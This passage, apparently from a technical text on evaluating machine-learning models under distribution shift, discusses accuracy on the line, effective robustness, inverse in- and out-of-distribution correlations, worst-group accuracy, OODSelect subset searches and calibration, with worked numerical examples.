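Researchers first saw such lines around 2019, when they repeated the data collection for well-known test sets such as ImageNet's. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) showed that the pattern is much more general. Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and random forests to large neural networks, and ran over 100,000 evaluations. In the table, R² is the share of variation in probit OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

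| Training data | OOD test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the collection | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, ImageNet pictures of the same classes | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW, satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
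| iWildCam, wildlife photographs | New cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, changing a model's size or regularisation, stopping its training early, or giving it as little as 1% of the training images moved it along the same line. The distance bounds in an earlier section do not predict this, because they limit only how far OOD accuracy can be from ID accuracy. Here OOD accuracy is well below ID accuracy but almost completely predictable from it. Baek and colleagues later found a similar line relating how often two models agree on OOD data to how often they agree on ID data, which is useful when test labels are missing.

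Miller and colleagues also found exceptions to the linear trend. On Camelyon17, the tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Strong data augmentation reduced it, but pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. On CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44. The trend was also less regular on a version of iWildCam that split training and ID test data differently.

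Pretraining moved models off the line only on some tasks. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or the satellite images were more accurate both in and out of distribution, but stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch. On iWildCam, the pretrained networks formed a different line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet contains objects photographed from many viewpoints, which helps with new wildlife cameras but not with satellite images, which are always taken from directly above.

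Even with a high R², the line can be too imprecise to rank similar models. Suppose that, on the probit scale, the slope is 0.9, ID accuracies have a standard deviation of 1, and OOD accuracies scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.1. R² is then 0.99. Near an OOD accuracy of 74%, a scatter of 0.1 is about 3 percentage points, which is more than most gains reported in papers on training methods. If the evaluation included only models whose ID accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.1, R² would fall to 0.45, even though the shift and the scatter were unchanged.

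### Why a line can arise

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which a line follows from the mathematics. Two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, are equally common. The inputs of each class are normally distributed around yμ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. The shift changes the mean from μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the standard deviation from σ to γσ. A linear classifier with weights θ answers according to the sign of θ·x, and its ID accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖). Substituting the shifted values gives

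probit(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) × probit(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

The last term depends on the angle between the weights and the random direction. With many features, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given weights, so the term is close to zero. For 100,000 features, α = 0.7, β = 0.5 and γ = σ = 1, its absolute value is below 0.005 with a probability of at least 95%. Both good and bad classifiers then lie very close to a line with slope 0.7.

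The derivation assumes that the direction of the shift is independent of the model. An adversary who chooses Δ after seeing the weights can break the linear relationship, and a model pretrained on data that contain information about Δ may lie above the line. The derivation also assumes that the data vary equally in all directions, before and after the shift. When the spread differs between directions, adding equal noise to all of them breaks the linear relationship, but scaling the existing spread does not. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, where replacing equal noise with noise that had the same covariance as the images raised R² from 0.44 to 0.93. The derivation's model of the data is far simpler than real photographs, but it correctly predicted which noise would restore the linear relationship.

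### Effective robustness

*Effective robustness* is a model's OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy that the line predicts from its ID accuracy. Taori and colleagues introduced the measure in 2020 for ImageNet models. An evaluator can compute it in four steps:

1. Train a range of baseline models by ordinary training on the ID data, with ID accuracies both below and above that of the model under test.
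2. Convert their ID and OOD accuracies to probits and fit a straight line, leaving out the model under test.
3. Put the tested model's ID accuracy into the line and convert the result back to a percentage.
4. Subtract this prediction from the model's measured OOD accuracy.

Suppose model A has 84.1% ID and 70% OOD accuracy, and model B has 90% and 73%. The probit of 84.1% is 1, so the line above predicts an OOD accuracy of Φ(0.9 − 0.5) = Φ(0.4) = 65.5% for A. The probit of 90% is 1.28, so the line predicts Φ(0.65) = 74.3% for B.

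| Question | Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model makes fewer errors on data like the OOD set? | OOD accuracy | 70% | **73%** |
| Which does better than ordinary models of equal ID accuracy? | Effective robustness | **+4.5 points** | −1.3 points |
| Which loses less when it moves from ID to OOD data? | Difference between the two accuracies | **14.1 points** | 17.0 points |

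A hospital choosing one of these models for patients like those in the OOD set should take B, but a researcher looking for a training method that helps under shift should look at A. If A's method kept its advantage on the probit scale in a model with 90% ID accuracy, that model would reach 78% on the OOD data. The advantage may shrink at higher accuracy, though, since Andreassen and colleagues found that pretrained models lose effective robustness as they gain accuracy during fine-tuning.

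Effective robustness is subject to sampling error from both test sets. Near B's accuracy, an error of 1 point in ID accuracy changes the predicted OOD accuracy by about 1.7 points. With 1,000 images in each test set, the standard error of effective robustness is about 2.1 points for both models, even if the line is exact. B is then indistinguishable from an ordinary model, and the evidence that A lies above the line is modest.

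High effective robustness also does not by itself make a model good. Miller and colleagues point out that replacing some of a model's answers with random ones can produce it. Take a ten-class model on the line with 97.7% ID and 90.3% OOD accuracy, and replace half its answers with random labels. Its accuracies fall to 53.9% and 50.2%. The line predicts only 34.0% OOD accuracy at that ID accuracy, so the degraded model has an effective robustness of +16 points. A report should therefore give ID and OOD accuracy alongside effective robustness.

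The measure must be read differently for a model that never trained on the ID data. When Miller and colleagues applied ImageNet models directly to CIFAR-10 images, the models' accuracies fell on a separate line, closer to the diagonal. Nothing in these models' training favoured the original CIFAR-10 test set over its repeat, so part of the usual loss in accuracy probably comes from training on CIFAR-10. The models were still less accurate on the repeat, which suggests that its images are also somewhat harder for current methods.

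### When higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy

The line relating OOD accuracy to in-distribution accuracy need not slope upward. In the earlier example with a stable cause X₁ and an unstable effect X₂, the predictor that used both had the lower error in training and the higher error in the test environment. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for the same reversal in real data in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They distinguish five patterns in how the two accuracies relate. Wenzel and colleagues had already found the first four in a large study of fine-tuned image models.

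| Pattern of the points | Explanation | Use of ID accuracy for choosing a model |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | The shift is mild | Good |
| Vertical line | Many solutions fit the ID data equally well, and some rely on features that fail OOD | None |
| Horizontal line at low OOD accuracy | The shift is so severe that nothing carries over | None |
| No clear trend | As for the vertical line, but the task is harder to learn, so ID accuracy varies too | Little |
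| Falling line | Training rewards features that mislead the model OOD | Harmful |

For the main experiment, Teney and colleagues took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 that differed only in their random seed. They retrained the last layer of each for one to ten epochs (passes through the data) with ten new seeds, which gave 1,000 models. They also trained sets of 24 last layers together, with a penalty for relying on the same features, to find models that ordinary training rarely produces. Within most of the ten networks, ordinary models with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy, although their ID accuracies covered a very narrow range. The models trained with the penalty covered a wider range and made this decline obvious. In some plots, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a peak and then fell.

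Earlier studies could miss the falling trends because of the models they sampled. When Teney and colleagues kept only ordinary models trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together, differences between the networks hid the trend within each one, and the plot showed the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had reported.

They then used standard training methods, without the diversity penalty, on five more datasets and found inverse correlations to some extent on four. On waterbirds, where the background is associated with the kind of bird, and on WildTime-arXiv, which tests shifts over time, choosing the epoch with the best ID accuracy meant accepting lower OOD accuracy. The same trade-off appears in results that others had published without commenting on it. In work by Gokhale and colleagues, OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises on three tests of whether one sentence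 follows from another, but the two rise together on question-answering tests with milder shifts.

This is a problem for the protocol in the previous section, because selecting models on data from the training domains discards any model that trades ID accuracy for OOD accuracy. An evaluator who tunes every method for ID accuracy and finds no trade-off has therefore not tested for one. Saving checkpoints throughout training and plotting them all, separately for each run, can reveal a trade-off, but using the plot to choose a checkpoint would again mean selecting on the test domain.

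Nobody knows how often falling lines occur, and Teney and colleagues do not claim that they are common. The trade-off on Camelyon17 is also avoidable, since methods that build in more knowledge of the task exceed both the best ID and the best OOD accuracy in their experiments. Teney and colleagues order the patterns by the size of the shift, from a rising line for mild shifts to a horizontal one for extreme shifts, but call this ordering informal. Size can't fully explain the pattern, since a shift that only reverses the link between a background and a label may barely change the inputs.

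### Label noise and nuisance features

Wrong labels in the training data can also make the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy negative. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, describe how this can happen when a model fits every training example, including the mislabelled ones. The features that determine the true label don't help the model fit a wrong one, so it memorises mislabelled examples through *nuisance features*, which are irrelevant to the task. The model puts small weights on these features, and their effects largely cancel out on new ID data. But if a shift moves many of the features against their weights, the small effects add up.

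Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia when an image's total score is positive, and the relevant features contribute 1 to the score of a patient who has it. The model also puts a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 nuisance features, which vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3 on ID data. Their total contribution has a standard deviation of 0.1 × 0.3 × √100 = 0.3, so they seldom change the diagnosis. If a new scanner lowers each of these features by 0.25, the score falls by 100 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 2.5 and the diagnosis becomes wrong. With only 20 nuisance features, the score would fall by 0.5 and the diagnosis would stay right.

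When some training labels are wrong, more training data can lower OOD accuracy, because at a fixed error rate a larger training set contains more wrong labels for the model to memorise. In a simulation with one relevant feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% wrong labels, larger training sets raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy, whereas both rose when the labels were clean.

However, the simulation used an unfavourable shift, whose direction Sanyal and colleagues computed from the trained model so that it moved every nuisance feature against its weight. As they rotated the shift away from that direction, the inverse correlation weakened, and near a right angle the correlation became positive. A random direction in 299 dimensions is nearly at a right angle to the weights, so a shift unrelated to the model would probably preserve the positive linear trend, as in the Gaussian model of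 Miller and colleagues. A spurious feature can produce a harmful shift without an adversary, because models learn to rely on the feature in training and its link to the label then changes.

Their two image experiments have this structure. In Colored MNIST, the networks had to tell digits below 5 from the rest. Colour matched the label in 35% of the images in one training group and 70% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images. Sanyal and colleagues varied the networks' width and trained each one until it made no training errors. Networks with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy when there was little label noise, but the correlation became negative with more noise.

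The second experiment used about 400 networks and satellite images of five kinds of site, such as military facilities. In 90% of the training images, the kind of site and the region of the world followed a fixed pairing. With clean labels, ID and OOD accuracy rose together. With a label-noise rate of 50%, they were inversely correlated among networks that fitted all the training labels. Among networks that did not, for example because training stopped early, the correlation was positive but weaker than with clean labels. When Sanyal and colleagues kept the noise but removed the link between region and label, the correlation was close to zero. The correlation therefore reversed only when the labels were noisy, the networks fitted them all and the region was a spurious feature.

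A noise rate of 50% is far higher than in most datasets, so the experiment shows that a reversal is possible but not that it is common. An evaluator can test for the risk by relabelling a sample of the training data and checking each model's training accuracy. If many labels are wrong and the models still reach 100% training accuracy, a line fitted to models that were trained on cleaner data or stopped earlier may not apply to them.

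### What a strong line implies about the benchmark

Many researchers use OOD benchmarks to test whether models rely on spurious features. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that a benchmark is unsuitable for this purpose if ID and OOD accuracy have a strong positive linear correlation across models. If relying on a spurious feature reduced accuracy on the OOD test data, models that relied on it more would have higher ID accuracy but lower OOD accuracy. A strong positive correlation suggests that the feature still helps on the test data, or at least does little harm, so the benchmark doesn't penalise reliance on it.

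They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal such reliance. An earlier workshop paper by Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives one such condition: the spurious correlation must reverse in the OOD data, or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise.

The pneumonia classifier can show why a slight weakening is not enough. Suppose the model sees an opacity score, with mean 1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones, and a marker score, with means ρ and −ρ. Both have a standard deviation of 1 and vary independently within each group, and the groups are equally large. A model that adds w times the marker score to the opacity score has an accuracy of

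Φ( (1 + wρ) / √(1 + w²) )

In the training data, ρ = 1.

| Marker in the data | Ignores marker (w = 0) | Some reliance (w = 0.5) | Full reliance (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training (ρ = 1) | 84.1% | 91.0% | 92.1% |
| Weaker (ρ = 0.5) | 84.1% | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Uninformative (ρ = 0) | 84.1% | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Reversed (ρ = −1) | 84.1% | 67.3% | 50.0% |

At ρ = 0.5, both models that use the marker are less accurate than in training but still more accurate than the one that ignores it, so an OOD test at this hospital would favour reliance on the marker. ρ must be below 0.41 for the model that relies fully on the marker to do worse than the one that ignores it.

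For the audit, Salaudeen and colleagues examined image datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, which includes Camelyon17 and the satellite images. They also examined Civil Comments, a set of about 2 million comments from news sites. Most of the leading datasets showed accuracy on the line, and the paper lists the few that meet its conditions. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that the Civil Comments results raised concern about spurious correlations in text as well. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest finding other suitable datasets by looking for events that changed a correlation in the real world, such as a pandemic.

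The motivating case is a dataset for detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube can do well at any hospital where most recorded cases had been treated, yet miss the untreated patients who need the diagnosis most.

Whether models fall on a line is an imperfect test of a benchmark. Gaussian noise disrupted the linear trend on CIFAR-10 without any spurious feature, so the lack of a line does not show that a dataset tests for reliance on one. Models can also fall on a rising line when a spurious feature harms all of them. Suppose every model in the example relies fully on the marker, and the models differ only in how much noise they add to both scores. If the marker is uninformative in the test data, each model's OOD probit is exactly half its ID probit. The points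 then form a perfect line, although every model would do better without the marker. An audit therefore has to include models that differ in how much they use the suspected feature. Teney and colleagues found the same sampling problem.

The line can also be read more favourably. The satellite and wildlife datasets contain changes of time and place that real users face, and they weren't designed to be easy. If better ordinary models are also better under such shifts, then improving ordinary accuracy is a sound way to improve OOD accuracy there, and choosing models by ID accuracy loses little OOD accuracy. This reading also fits the DomainBed result that specialised training methods rarely beat ordinary training by much. Many researchers also take the line as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. However, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures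 from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the line can result from pooling different kinds of OOD examples.

The two readings conflict less than the word "misspecified" suggests, because they concern different uses of a benchmark. A wildlife agency that adds cameras like its existing ones can rely on OOD accuracy rising with in-distribution accuracy for that shift. A hospital where the chest tubes will be missing can't rely on this trend and needs to test the model on X-rays of untreated patients, even if such patients are rare and the model's average accuracy across hospitals looks excellent.

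### Whether question-answering tests reveal known shortcuts

A more direct check is to measure a model's reliance on a known spurious feature separately and see whether its OOD scores reflect it. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus et al., 2025) did this for models that answer questions about a text. Researchers had already documented several shortcuts in such models, meaning simple cues that often lead to the right answer without an understanding of the question. The OOD datasets differed greatly in how well they estimated robustness to these shortcuts, and some did worse than a simple ID evaluation.

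One possible reason is that different datasets share cues. Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues warn in *Think Twice* that OOD question-answering sets may have the same bias as the training set, and they propose a way to measure how far a model relies on any known spurious feature.

A shared cue can give the model that relies on it more the higher OOD accuracy. Suppose the answer often stands next to a word from the question. Model C answers 90% of questions correctly when this cue points to the right answer and 60% when it does not. Model D scores 82% and 78%. If the cue works for 80% of the questions in an OOD set, C scores 84.0% and D scores 81.2%. D scores higher only if the cue works for fewer than about 69% of the questions. Splitting the same questions by whether the cue works shows a difference of 30 points for C and 4 for D. This comparison needs no new data, only a guess about which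 cue to look for.

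## What a single accuracy figure hides

Suppose a test set contains four groups of patients, and two models have these accuracies:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (45% of cases) | 96% | 90% |
| Group 2 (45%) | 96% | 90% |
| Group 3 (5%) | 40% | 80% |
| Group 4 (5%) | 40% | 80% |
| Average over cases | **90.4%** | 89.0% |
| Average over groups | 68% | **85%** |
| Worst group | 40% | **80%** |

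Model A is more accurate if future patients come in the same proportions as in this test set, and B is more accurate if the four groups are equally common. B overtakes A once the two small groups together exceed 13% of cases, slightly more than their 10% share here. Readers cannot work this out if an evaluator reports only 90.4% and 89.0%.

### Worst-group accuracy

*Worst-group accuracy* is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. It is also the lowest accuracy that any mix of the groups could produce, because an average cannot be lower than the lowest value in it. If accuracy within each group stays the same, B's accuracy will be at least 80% under any subpopulation shift among these four groups, while A's could fall to 40%. Neither figure covers groups missing from the test.

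Yu and colleagues note that most OOD benchmarks report the average over test environments, while benchmarks for subpopulation shift emphasise the worst group. A would score higher on the first kind and B on the second.

The minimum is unreliable when groups are small. If the test set above has 1,000 cases, groups 3 and 4 have 50 each, so the 95% interval for A's 40% is about ±14 points. That is precise enough to distinguish 40% from 80%, but not 75% from 80%.

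The minimum is also biased downwards. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of ten groups, with 100 test cases per group, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 4 points and the lowest of the ten will be about 74% on average. With four such groups, it would be about 76%. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) shows the same effect in a statistical model, where expected worst-group accuracy falls as the number of groups grows. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), the models output sets of labels that should contain the right one 90% of the time in every group. The lowest group's rate averaged 86% to 88%, mainly because it was a minimum, and even a simulated procedure that was exactly valid fell short of 90%.

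Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured how chance affects the worst group's score when developers compare prompts, the instructions given to a language model. One task was to recognise toxic comments that mentioned any of eight identities, such as a religion or race. When they redrew the test data at random, the identity with the lowest score stayed lowest in fewer than half of the redraws. The best of 36 prompts raised the worst group's score by 1.9 percentage points, less than the 2.7 points that chance alone would give the best of 36 equally good prompts.

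The worst-group score can also understate an improvement. On a similar task in six languages, one prompt raised the score for Amharic, initially the lowest, by 6.1 points. The worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points because German then had the lowest score. Marchenko and Somov therefore recommend also reporting the gain for the group that initially scored lowest.

*Stylized Meta-Album* proposes a steadier measure based on the three worst groups instead of only the worst one. Marchenko and Somov found that smoothed measures like this give more repeatable results, but only because they rank prompts in almost the same order as the ordinary mean. A table of every group's accuracy, with the number of cases and an interval for each, avoids the need to choose between these summaries.

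Splitting the data further can make differences harder to detect. Marchenko and Somov divided one test set into ten random groups, keeping the examples and predictions the same. The number of prompts with a significant gain fell from 17 to none, although the average gain had not changed. Testing more groups also raises the risk of false alarms. If an evaluator tests 20 independent groups at the 5% level and no group truly differs, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%.

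The toolbox that Sutariya and Petersen (2025) describe in *meval* limits both problems. The user sets a minimum group size and a maximum number of attributes to combine. The toolbox then compares each group only with its opposite (women under 25 with men aged 25 or over, for example) and corrects for the number of tests. Sutariya and Petersen also warn against choosing which groups to test after seeing the results.

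### Groups without labels

Evaluators often lack group labels, but anyone who can measure accuracy has class labels. Yu and colleagues cite a benchmark in which choosing models by their worst-class accuracy worked well without group labels.

Worst-class accuracy can reveal failures that an overall score hides. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, trained white blood cell classifiers on images from one scanner and tested them on images from others. On one new collection, classifiers based on the networks DinoBloom-B and DINOv2-B had average F1 scores of 0.55 and 0.65 across five cell types. But the DinoBloom-B classifier recognised only 16% of lymphocytes, a common type of white blood cell, while the DINOv2-B classifier recognised 82%.

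It does not help when the neglected group is spread over all classes. If groups 1 and 3 in the opening example are the patients with pneumonia and groups 2 and 4 are those without, model A is 90.4% accurate on each class, which hides its 40% accuracy on two of the groups.

Software can also propose groups, but they may be the wrong ones. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) used SpRAy, a method that clusters images by which parts of them influenced the model's answer. On one dataset, Follicles, using the true group labels to choose a model picked the one that generalised best. With SpRAy's groups, validation scores had no meaningful relation to test scores, so the choice was close to random. SpRAy may have found a different spurious feature, but nobody could check without labels for that feature.

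### How OODSelect finds hidden failures

Salaudeen and colleagues search for failures without first proposing groups. They use a method called OODSelect to look for OOD examples on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse, even if models with higher ID accuracy do better on the test set as a whole (accuracy on the line).

Pooled accuracy can hide a subgroup on which the models rank in the opposite order. Suppose three models have in-distribution accuracies of 80%, 85% and 90%. On 70% of the patients at a new hospital they score 70%, 80% and 90%, and on the other 30% they score 65%, 60% and 55%. Their overall accuracies are 68.5%, 74.0% and 79.5%, so the model with the best overall accuracy is the worst choice for 30% of the patients.

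The search has four steps:

1. Train many different models on the same data and measure the ID accuracy of each.
2. Record whether each model classifies each OOD example correctly.
3. Choose a subset size S. Give every OOD example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise

   corr(ID accuracy, weighted OOD accuracy) + λ(S − Σⱼ sⱼ)²

   where both accuracies are on the probit scale and the second term keeps the total weight close to S.
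4. Measure the correlation on the selected examples again, using models that played no part in the search.

Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and repeated the search for many subset sizes. For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset they list with a Pearson correlation of −0.3 or below. The last column gives Spearman's rank correlation, which a few extreme models cannot dominate.

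| OOD test data | Correlation, all examples | Largest subset | Pearson, subset | Spearman, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Civil Comments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS, everyday photographs | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
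| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that outliers do not drive their results, which fits the X-ray and comment data. For hospital 5 and PACS, however, the rank correlation is positive, so a few extreme models probably produced the negative Pearson correlation, and PACS shows little sign of a hidden reversal.

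The X-rays are the strongest case. The models were trained on four public collections to decide whether an image showed any abnormality, and the OOD images came from a fifth, MIMIC-CXR. On a subset of 30,000 images (42% of the total), both correlations were −0.99, an almost complete reversal of the models' order. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, or with an enlarged central chest cavity.

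Of the selected X-rays, 39% showed no abnormality, compared with 38% of the full set, so the selected patients were not simply sicker. A label for pleural conditions applied to 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of the full set, but this 7-point difference is too small for the label alone to identify the affected patients. The proportions by sex, race and presence of medical devices also differed significantly.

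In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis quotes the co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The upper end of that range overstates what the correlations show. With a correlation of −0.46, models that are better on average tend to do worse on the subset, but the best one isn't necessarily the worst there. The near-perfect reversal on 42% of the X-rays supports the claim much better.

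### Could the subset be an artefact?

A search through thousands of examples for a negative correlation will usually find one, even if only by chance. The main safeguard is the retest on new models, which would not have repeated the errors if the search had only exploited accidental errors of particular models. The reversal on the X-rays also persisted, in weaker form, when the search and the retest used different families of network.

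Salaudeen and colleagues also tested random subsets, which kept a positive correlation on most datasets. Subsets of different sizes, which they searched for separately, overlapped more than chance would predict. Selecting the OOD examples furthest from the training data in CLIP's representation often gave positive correlations and missed the negative ones found with OODSelect, so distance did not identify these failures.

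Wrong test labels are harder to rule out. In a task with two classes, a model that reads 90% of images correctly scores 10% on mislabelled ones, while a model that reads 80% correctly scores 20%. Mislabelled images alone would therefore reverse the models' ranking completely, and the reversal would appear again in the retest on new models. Salaudeen and colleagues address this by examining the images that the most models got wrong, and report correlations near zero. Their detailed results are less clear, with correlations of −0.44 for the 7,500 hardest X-rays and −0.51 for the 500 hardest images from hospital 5.

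Label errors are still unlikely to explain the whole X-ray result. In this simple model, more than half of a subset must be mislabelled before the correlation turns negative. For the subset of 55,000, that would mean over 27,500 wrong labels, or 38% of the test set.

The retest covers new models but not new examples. A hospital could not use the published list of images to tell which of its own patients are at risk. It would need a description of the subset, such as "patients with pleural conditions", and would have to test it on patients not used in the search. Salaudeen and colleagues tried to generate descriptions with language models, but the results were inconsistent. For PACS, one suggestion was "extreme weather conditions", although the test images are sketches.

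### Why one OOD test set cannot stand for another

Accuracy can vary as much between test sets as between groups. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven OPT and OLMo2 language models, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They used 32, 64 or 128 examples from one of two datasets, SNLI or MNLI, then tested each model on the other dataset and six more. The table shows results for two of the models after fine-tuning on 128 examples.

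| Model fine-tuned on SNLI | SNLI (ID) | MNLI | SciTail | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 96.1% | 86.0% | 76.8% | 49.7% |
| OLMo2 32B | 98.0% | 84.1% | 60.7% | 69.6% |

Guessing would give 50% on each. OPT 30B would appear to generalise well if tested only on MNLI, and not at all if tested only on PAWS. OPT leads by 16 points on SciTail and trails by 20 on PAWS.

Boglioni and colleagues also asked whether progress on one OOD set goes with progress on another. Both might rise during fine-tuning simply because the model gets better at the task, so they removed the effect of ID accuracy. For each OOD set, they fitted a curve that predicts a checkpoint's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy, and recorded the difference e between actual and predicted accuracy. The *partial correlation* between two sets d₁ and d₂ is then

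ρ = corr(e₁, e₂), calculated over the checkpoints

The differences resemble effective robustness, except that the curve runs through checkpoints of one model instead of through many models. A checkpoint that does better than expected on both sets contributes to a positive correlation.

The same two test sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. Correlations were not stronger in larger models, and neither training dataset consistently produced higher ones.

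This is good evidence against relying on a single test set, but weaker evidence that generalisation has no common component. The correlations describe fluctuations during fine-tuning, not differences between finished models. OPT was also close to chance on several test sets, where fluctuations are mostly noise and would show little correlation even if generalisation had a common component. The study covers one type of task with only three runs per setting, and Boglioni and colleagues could not establish whether the models had seen the test sets in pretraining.

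### Confidence under shift

A model that is wrong more often after a shift does less harm if its confidence falls too, because users can then check the doubtful cases. *Calibration* is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). The evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence, often 15 of them, and computes

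ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) · |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n the total. For example, if a model gives 600 predictions with 95% confidence and is right on 90% of them, and gives 400 with 70% confidence and is right on 70%, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.03.

In Sharma and Tapadiva's study of white blood cells, calibration was almost perfect on the original scanner and very poor elsewhere. They trained a linear classifier on the representations from each of 15 frozen, pretrained image networks. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.004 on held-out images from the original collection and 0.35 on three collections made with other equipment, where the classifiers were overconfident.

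*Temperature scaling*, a common remedy, divides the model's scores by a number T before converting them into probabilities. A T above 1 lowers the confidence without changing which class comes first. Sharma and Tapadiva compared several ways of choosing T:

| Data used to choose T | ECE on the new collections |
|---|---|
| No scaling | 0.35 |
| Held-out images from the original scanner | 0.31 |
| 4 labelled images from the new collection | 0.17 |
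| 16 labelled images | 0.10 |
| 32 labelled images | 0.09 |
| All labelled images | 0.07 |

Fitting the temperature T on data from the original scanner did not help because the classifiers were already well calibrated there, so the best T was close to 1. Fitting T on a few labels from the new source gave most of the possible improvement in calibration. Accuracy stayed as low as before, since temperature scaling does not change the predicted class.

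The model that is best calibrated before a shift may not be the best calibrated after it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers based on 16 image networks on satellite images with simulated clouds, sensor noise and motion blur. Under medium cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, and nearly all the classifiers became more overconfident. The accuracy rankings on clear and cloudy images had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.39, but the rankings by expected calibration error (ECE) had a correlation of only 0.07.

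Lehmann and colleagues also tested whether users could avoid errors by setting aside low-confidence predictions. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy was 15%, but the models were still so confident that this rule would have accepted nearly every prediction. The clouds were artificial and the heaviest covered the whole image, so the results show how the method can fail but don't measure how often it would fail in practice.

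Chance variation inflates ECE, especially in small groups. Even a perfectly calibrated model has a positive measured ECE, because accuracy in each bin varies by chance. If all its predictions have 80% confidence, its measured ECE averages about 0.045 with 50 cases and 0.005 with 5,000. Sutariya and Petersen therefore consider ordinary ECE unsuitable for comparing groups of different sizes, and their toolbox includes a version that corrects for this bias.

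A low ECE can also come from a useless model. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, a model that always answers "healthy" with 90% confidence has an ECE of 0. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, summed over the classes and averaged over patients. It would be 0.18 for this model and 0 for a perfect one. Reporting both measures helps distinguish a model with useful confidence from one that only matches the base rate.

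### Error costs, and when an average is enough

Two models with the same accuracy can make errors of very different importance. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. Model E misses 20 of them and raises 80 false alarms, while model F misses 70 and raises 30. Both are 90% accurate. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a missed case as 20, E's errors total 480 units and F's total 1,430.

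The AUC doesn't show such differences either, because it does not depend on the decision threshold. In Sutariya and Petersen's test on chest X-rays, the AUC did not differ significantly between racial groups, but at a shared threshold the model wrongly labelled patients with a disease as having no finding more often in some groups than in others. An evaluator should therefore report both kinds of error at the threshold that users will apply.

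An average over cases is the right summary if the test cases occur in the same proportions as in use, an error does about the same harm in every group, and the aim is to minimise total errors. A wildlife agency that sorts photographs from its existing cameras might meet all three conditions. It should prefer model A from the opening example, which would make 14 fewer errors than B per 1,000 photographs. The average is also more precise than the worst-group score for detecting small improvements. In Marchenko and Somov's tests, chance alone produced gains about three times as large in the worst-group score as in the score for the whole test set.

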